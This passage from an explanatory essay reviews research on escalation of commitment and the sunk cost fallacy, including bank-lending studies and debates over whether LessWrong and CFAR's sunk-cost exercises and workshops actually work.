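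Gunia and colleagues picked economics majors because these students know that honoring sunk costs is irrational, and the result suggests that knowing this does not fully prevent people from doing it. But an experiment with 33 participants can't measure an effect precisely, and there is some reason to doubt a large effect from a short writing task. The practical advice to bring in a true outsider is still sensible, because outsiders are less likely to have supported the project. However, they also know less about it and may miss good reasons to continue.

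It is also unclear how long a change of manager helps. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022), in *Does change of responsibility reduce escalating commitment?*, replicated and extended Staw's work to examine this. The first of their two experiments gave no evidence that the effect was stable over time, and FORRT classes the replication as mixed. One reason to expect the benefit to fade is that a successor who decides to put in another $5 million has made a choice of their own and is no longer a newcomer at the next review.

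### Evidence from banks

Experiments with imaginary investments can isolate a cause, but the participants' careers don't depend on their choices. Bank records are a good place to look for the same effects in real decisions, because banks regularly have to decide whether to keep supporting troubled loans.

Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the credit window*, followed 132 California banks over nine years. When senior executives left, banks tended to set aside more money for expected loan losses and to write off more bad loans. Neither the amount set aside nor the amount written off predicted departures, which counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that banks remove executives once bad loans come to light.

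The finding fits the idea that newcomers admit a predecessor's mistakes more easily, but there are other possible explanations. A bank that changes its leadership may tighten its lending policy at the same time. New executives also benefit from recognizing losses quickly, while people still blame the previous team, because later results will look better. They might therefore write off loans that borrowers would eventually have repaid. Causation can also run from bad loans to turnover, at least in other parts of banking. In *Credit and Punishment*, Gao, Kleiner and Pacelli (2017) studied nearly 1,500 corporate bankers and found that they were more likely to leave after a default, bankruptcy or rating downgrade among their borrowers.

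McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002), in *Banking on commitment*, studied attempts to reduce escalation in commercial lending. Closer monitoring of lenders and changes of decision-maker both reduced it. However, some lenders resisted downgrading their borrowers' risk ratings when the organization was likely to intervene, and escalated their commitment to those borrowers. McNamara and colleagues call this "intervention avoidance".

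Any system that relies on the original decision-maker to report problems has a serious weakness. If a poor rating brings closer scrutiny or means a loan officer loses the account, the officer has a reason to keep the rating high, and the loans that most need review may never get it. A bank could reduce the problem by reviewing some loans at random or on a fixed schedule, or by having someone else assign the ratings.

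Changing the decision-maker is the best supported of these remedies because of the two studies. It has some support from experiments with executives and from real lending decisions, while most of the evidence for the other techniques comes from imaginary projects.

### When stopping is the mistake

Like the SCE-8, almost all of this research counts stopping as the right answer. *A critical evaluation of different interventions against escalation of commitment*, a project that Stefan Schulz-Hardt led for the German research funder DFG from 2012 to 2016, began from an objection to this assumption. A technique that only made people more afraid of risk would have done as well in the earlier tests as one that made them better at judging projects.

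In the earlier $9 million example, stopping saved $0.4 million if the product was poor but gave up $0.5 million if it was good. Suppose a company has equal numbers of poor and good products and adopts a procedure that makes managers 20 percentage points more likely to stop either kind. It would abandon more failing projects but lose money overall.

Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester (2026) do treat the two mistakes separately. In two experiments with innovation managers, they found that having persisted with a failing project affects later escalation differently from having abandoned a promising one. Companies will find it much harder to learn from abandoning a promising project, because they usually never find out that it would have succeeded, whereas a project that continues and fails leaves a record of its losses.

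## How do LessWrong and CFAR teach people to handle sunk costs, and does it work?

A company can hand a failing project to a new manager, but someone wondering whether to finish a PhD has to make that decision themselves. Members of the rationalist community, which developed around the online forum LessWrong after it opened in 2009, have tried to devise exercises for such decisions. In 2012, some of them founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning.

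Eliezer Yudkowsky, who started LessWrong, used CFAR's *Center for Applied Rationality*, an appeal to readers of his Harry Potter fan fiction, to argue for practice. He wrote that the people behind CFAR had several friends who were unsure whether to finish a PhD and seemed very attached to the years they had already spent. These friends knew about the sunk cost fallacy and were very interested in decision theory, yet others had to argue them out of this reasoning at some length. Yudkowsky thought this was because they had never practiced overcoming it.

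The story fits what Arkes and Blumer found among economics students, but it doesn't show that the friends should have quit. A student who has finished three years of a four-year degree can get it with one more year of work. That may be worth doing even if the student gives a bad reason for it.

### Three exercises from 2011

In 2011, the Singularity Institute, the AI research nonprofit where CFAR began, held brainstorming sessions on which reasoning skills people could practice. The resulting list, posted on LessWrong, included three exercises on sunk costs.

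In the first, you imagine that you are a stranger who has just teleported into your life. A variant adds that everybody knows about the swap and expects you to change course suddenly. If you would quit only in the variant, you are probably staying because you worry about how quitting would look, which is a present cost that you can weigh against the others.

This is an imaginary version of replacing the manager, and it probably has the same weakness, because the stranger you imagine is likely to have your tastes and your optimism. If you also imagine having none of your memories, you may overlook good reasons for having started.

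In the second exercise, you restate the sunk cost as an option you now hold. If you have paid $100 toward a $150 item, you replace "I paid $100" with "I can buy this for $50". If the item is now worth $80 to you, paying the last $50 would gain you $30, but you might give up if you compared the $80 with the full price. If the item is worth only $30, paying would lose you $20. The restatement gives the right answer in both cases (unless you have a better use for the $50), so it could also help people who quit too early.

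In the third exercise, you imagine that you bought the option on eBay for a penny. A student one year into a four-year PhD would imagine having paid a penny for the right to earn the degree in three years, then ask whether they would use it. One reader objected that the penny might make the degree itself seem worthless, because people so often treat price as a sign of value. Answers to the version of the ski question in which nobody had paid for either trip support this objection. Imagining the option as a gift would avoid the problem.

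The instructions for all three exercises told people to notice any difference in their thinking without trying to change their decision. This guards against quitting for the sake of it. It also means nobody can fail, so doing the exercises doesn't show whether a person has learned anything.

### The booklets and a disputed answer

By early 2012, Yudkowsky, Anna Salamon (who later led CFAR) and several helpers had completed their first full session, which was on sunk costs. They compared learning rationality from essays to learning baseball from essays, and wanted people to drill one small skill at a time, as students do in algebra.

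Participants alternated between watching slides and doing as many booklet exercises as they could in three minutes. In the "transfer step" that followed, pairs looked for sunk costs in their own past and probable future. The designers said they were not yet sure how to structure this step, although it was the only part about using the rule outside the lesson.

Local groups could run the session themselves. *Meetup : [Cambridge] Sunk Cost Kata* invited LessWrong readers to one at MIT (a kata is a martial arts practice routine). One reader was especially curious about how people notice they are committing the fallacy, which is probably the hardest part.

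In the first booklet, participants read short stories and marked whether each one contained a sunk cost and whether it contained the fallacy. In one, Sandra has left her job in Los Angeles and moved to New York to be with her boyfriend. She is getting bored, they haven't had a really interesting conversation in months, and the narrator wonders whether it is time to move on. The answer key marks this as a fallacy because Sandra is acting as though her past costs are relevant. But a reader pointed out that the story never says Sandra sees the move as a reason to stay, so it could just be background.

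The designers could have fixed the story by having Sandra say, "I can't leave him after giving up my job." But that would give the answer away, so the exercise would no longer test whether people can spot the error. Another reader disputed a story about Ellery, who has slightly burnt some soup that would cost $12 to replace. Ellery has to eat something, so the $12 is a future cost that she has good reason to consider.

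The designers had already found that writing examples was a bottleneck and took a surprisingly different talent from inventing exercises. Mistakes in the examples matter because a learner who accepts the answer about Sandra may come to treat any mention of past costs as an error.

Another booklet covers the stories people tell about their purchases. In its example, someone has bought a year's supply of peanut butter without tasting it. They would like to say they cleverly bought good peanut butter in bulk, not that they filled a cupboard with something horrible. The booklet contrasts both stories with the unchangeable fact that forcing it down won't bring the money back. This seems a good exercise for people who persist in order to justify themselves, since it has them put the flattering story into words.

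### Check Consequentialism

Yudkowsky soon admitted in CFAR's *SotW* (2012), short for "skill of the week", that the booklet format had not worked very well and had been a dumb thing to try. He wrote that audiences were unenthusiastic, but he wasn't sure whether the exercises were too easy, people disliked doing them alone, or something else was wrong. CFAR offered readers $50 for any new exercise it tested and $500 for any it adopted.

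The skill was "Check Consequentialism", the habit of judging an action by the future events it causes. A student who asks what good will come of two more years on a PhD may not think of anything. But the simple question often fails, because the student can answer, "My years of work won't have been wasted! That's good!" This sounds like a benefit, and people can nearly always find something good to say about a choice that tempts them.

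Yudkowsky therefore suggested asking when and where the consequence occurs and how long it lasts. A higher salary passes this test because it arrives after graduation and might last for decades. "Not having wasted my years" has no date or place, because the years are over whatever the student does. If a reason fails the test, the student makes a small effort to find a real consequence behind it, and then decides.

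In a trial of the unit, some participants took this too far, arguing that quitting would have the bad consequence of abandoning a sunk cost. A comment under the post points out that any rule, however stupid, looks sensible if you treat breaking it as infinitely bad. But you can take the feeling into account if you estimate how bad it will be. Someone who expects to feel sick for about three days after quitting can weigh those three days against two years of work. This is a practical answer to Doody, since it counts embarrassment and regret without treating them as decisive.

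One reader proposed a game that could replace the booklets. Players imagine they have driven 45 minutes to a new restaurant and don't like the look of it. If they stay, they will eat in 25 minutes, with an 80 percent chance that they won't enjoy the meal. If they go home, they will have decent leftovers in 50 minutes. Each player writes down a choice. A judge who was out of the room then hears only the waiting times and the odds, and chooses too. Players score a point if they agree with the judge.

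The judge doesn't know about the 45-minute drive, so it can't affect their decision. The game can also include cases where the judge would continue. But readers soon found flaws in the example. The restaurant meal costs money, and staying tells you whether to come back. They suggested fixes, such as setting the story on a trip to another city, and one said a clean example was harder to write than it looked.

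### Are LessWrong members curing the wrong problem?

Some members doubted that the error needed so much attention. LessWrong's index page on the subject, *Sunk-Cost Fallacy*, lists two skeptical posts from the winter when the booklets came out. In one, *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, Gwern argues that many supposed cases are not errors of reasoning. Concorde, the British and French supersonic airliner, was a commercial disaster, but the politicians and officials behind it kept funding it because that was in their own interest, which a lesson on sunk costs would not have changed.

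Gwern thinks persistence may help individuals learn, because people who keep quitting early never find out what a finished project is worth. Gwern also finds little evidence that the sunk cost error does individuals much harm. In two African studies, people who got mosquito nets free used them as much as people who paid a subsidized price. In one of these studies, the same households committed the error when they answered hypothetical questions. People who fail such questions may therefore already behave well, which should worry anyone who measures training with a questionnaire.

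The case is weaker elsewhere. A study of professional basketball found that coaches overused players their teams had picked early in the draft. Gwern replies that nobody showed any effect on wins, that the overuse came to only 10 to 20 minutes a game, and that a later analysis found a smaller effect. But a game lasts 48 minutes, so giving even 10 of them to the wrong player is not trivial. The lack of a proven effect on wins also doesn't show that the error does little harm.

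Gwern concludes that the real bias is thoughtlessness, meaning that people mostly don't consider a project's value at all. If so, a reminder at the right moment should be enough to correct it. That may be true for someone sitting through a dull film, but reminders did little to help the executives in Boulding's study, who had a commitment to defend.

LessWrong members argued at more length about whether people trained to ignore sunk costs would abandon too much. One suggestion was that the fallacy stops people from switching whenever something better comes along and leaving more and more projects unfinished. A member replied with a calculation. Suppose you are two hours into a five-hour task that pays $200 when you hear of another five-hour task that pays $300. Finishing the first pays $67 for each remaining hour, while the second pays $60 an hour, so finishing the first is the better choice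 even if you ignore the two hours you have already spent.

This is correct, but it relies on accurate estimates. If the new task paid $350, it would look better at $70 an hour. But new projects often take longer than expected, and if this one took six hours, it would pay about $58 an hour. Gwern describes a program that always picks the option it estimates to be best but is too optimistic about new ones, so it never finishes anything. Someone who learns to ignore sunk costs but still makes poor forecasts could have the same problem.

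Two replies on the forum seem better. One member proposed teaching people to forecast accurately before teaching them about sunk costs, as project managers do. Another suggested asking first whether now is a good time to reconsider. Someone who is in the middle of the work and has learned nothing new can trust the original decision, but should look at the whole project afresh if circumstances have changed or they face a new commitment. This keeps people from reopening the question every time they get bored.

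### Has anyone shown that it works?

The direct evidence on the sunk cost session is informal. Salamon tried it on newcomers and on LessWrong members, and reported that they seemed interested and started noticing the fallacy in their own lives. A critic pointed out that she had once wanted ways to measure rationality before any exercises. She answered that writing exercises didn't make the lack of measures any worse, and that a dance class had improved her dancing without measuring it.

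The critic replied that martial arts masters and psychotherapy gurus could say the same, and that beginners taught to notice "post-colonial alienation" would get better at noticing that too. Another member defended the session, arguing that sunk costs are well defined, so you can check whether someone has found a real one. That is true in principle, but Salamon did not report checking, and the dispute over Sandra shows that even the answer key could be wrong.

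LessWrong's 2012 member survey, which can look like stronger evidence, included five reasoning questions added by CFAR, and 1,101 people answered at least one. Forty-six percent of members solved a logic puzzle that 13 percent of undergraduates had solved in earlier research. Members with the closest ties to the forum did better than those with the weakest, 58 percent to 31 percent, and intelligence explained little of the gap.

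However, none of the five questions was about sunk costs. They covered logic, patience with money, sample sizes, and the influence of a decoy option and a random number. Answering them well is weak evidence that someone can resist sunk costs, because research that Gwern describes found almost no correlation between resisting sunk costs and resisting other biases.

CFAR also promised randomized tests, which Yudkowsky said in an early appeal were already under way. In December 2013, CFAR reported that it had randomly admitted 15 applicants to its first workshops and kept 17 as a comparison group. A year later, income, happiness and exercise had not visibly improved. The admitted applicants scored higher on short questionnaires about emotional stability (p = 0.002) and confidence in solving problems (p = 0.007), but CFAR had measured many outcomes, and some were likely to differ by chance.

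With groups this small, a workshop would have to shift an outcome by about one standard deviation for the trial to have an 80 percent chance of finding a statistically significant effect. The trial is therefore evidence against large benefits, but it provides little evidence about modest ones. CFAR reported no results on sunk costs from the trial.

CFAR promised to publish the full results soon and to run another trial if it could pay for one. Two years later it had still not published them, and its staff conceded that this was a mistake. They had held the results back because they thought the trial was too small to be informative. A list of workshop surveys that they posted at about the same time includes no second randomized trial.

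CFAR's next study had no comparison group. Keys explains in *2015 Longitudinal Study* that a randomized design would have meant finding people who wanted to attend and keeping them away for a year. The study surveyed 135 people before a workshop and about a year after it. They reported being happier (d = 0.19), feeling less stuck in life (d = 0.31) and using better approaches to projects (d = 0.45). Income and working hours did not change.

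People may have improved for other reasons, or learned at the workshop which answers sounded good. If participants were simply maturing, for example, those who waited longer before the second survey should have improved more, but Keys found that they hadn't. This doesn't rule out the possibility that people gave answers that made them look good, and Keys puts less weight on the questions where the workshop had taught people what to say.

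The study tested four biases, again not including sunk costs, and found no detectable change. For three of the four, it didn't detect the bias in participants at all. Participants did say that they finished what they set out to do more often than before, which is some evidence against the worry that the workshops turn people into habitual quitters.

CFAR kept collecting similar data. Dan from CFAR later commented that he was analyzing a couple of years of it, and that CFAR's 2017 impact report had focused on what its alumni were doing for the world. Bishop and colleagues, whose class relied on similar practice, did measure sunk cost reasoning directly.

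### What CFAR teaches now

CFAR no longer seems to treat sunk costs as a separate subject. Its handbook presents the results of roughly the first five years of development, and none of the listed chapters is named for sunk costs. Sabien (2021) warns in *Participant Handbook* that neither the book nor the workshop is a set of straightforward instructions for thinking more clearly.

Some of the general techniques could still help. In goal factoring, people list the goals that an activity serves and look for better ways to reach them. Someone who did this for a PhD might find that their only remaining reason to continue was "not wasting three years". In trigger-action planning, people choose a cue and a response to it. For example, they could plan to ask what happens next whenever they hear themselves say "after all I've put into this".

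CFAR (2025) says it was active from 2012 to 2020 and then quiet until mid-2025. It restarted with workshops in November 2025 and January 2026, and *Upcoming CFAR Workshop* (Davis_Kingsley and pregreene, 2026) announced another for September 2026. The classes CFAR listed for the new program include goal factoring and trigger-action planning but none on sunk costs. New material covers topics such as pride in craftsmanship and where people find the energy for hard work. Leah, who taught at CFAR in its early days and called the job "defensive driving for your brain", noticed a bigger emphasis on being receptive to the world, and a current staff member agreed.

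CFAR has also asked readers what data it should collect to measure the workshops' effects. It could start by giving participants the SCE-8 before and after a workshop, along with some projects they ought to finish. Each workshop has about 25 participants, so CFAR would need roughly five workshops to reliably detect an improvement as small as the one in the Texas economics class, and more to compare participants with people still waiting to attend.
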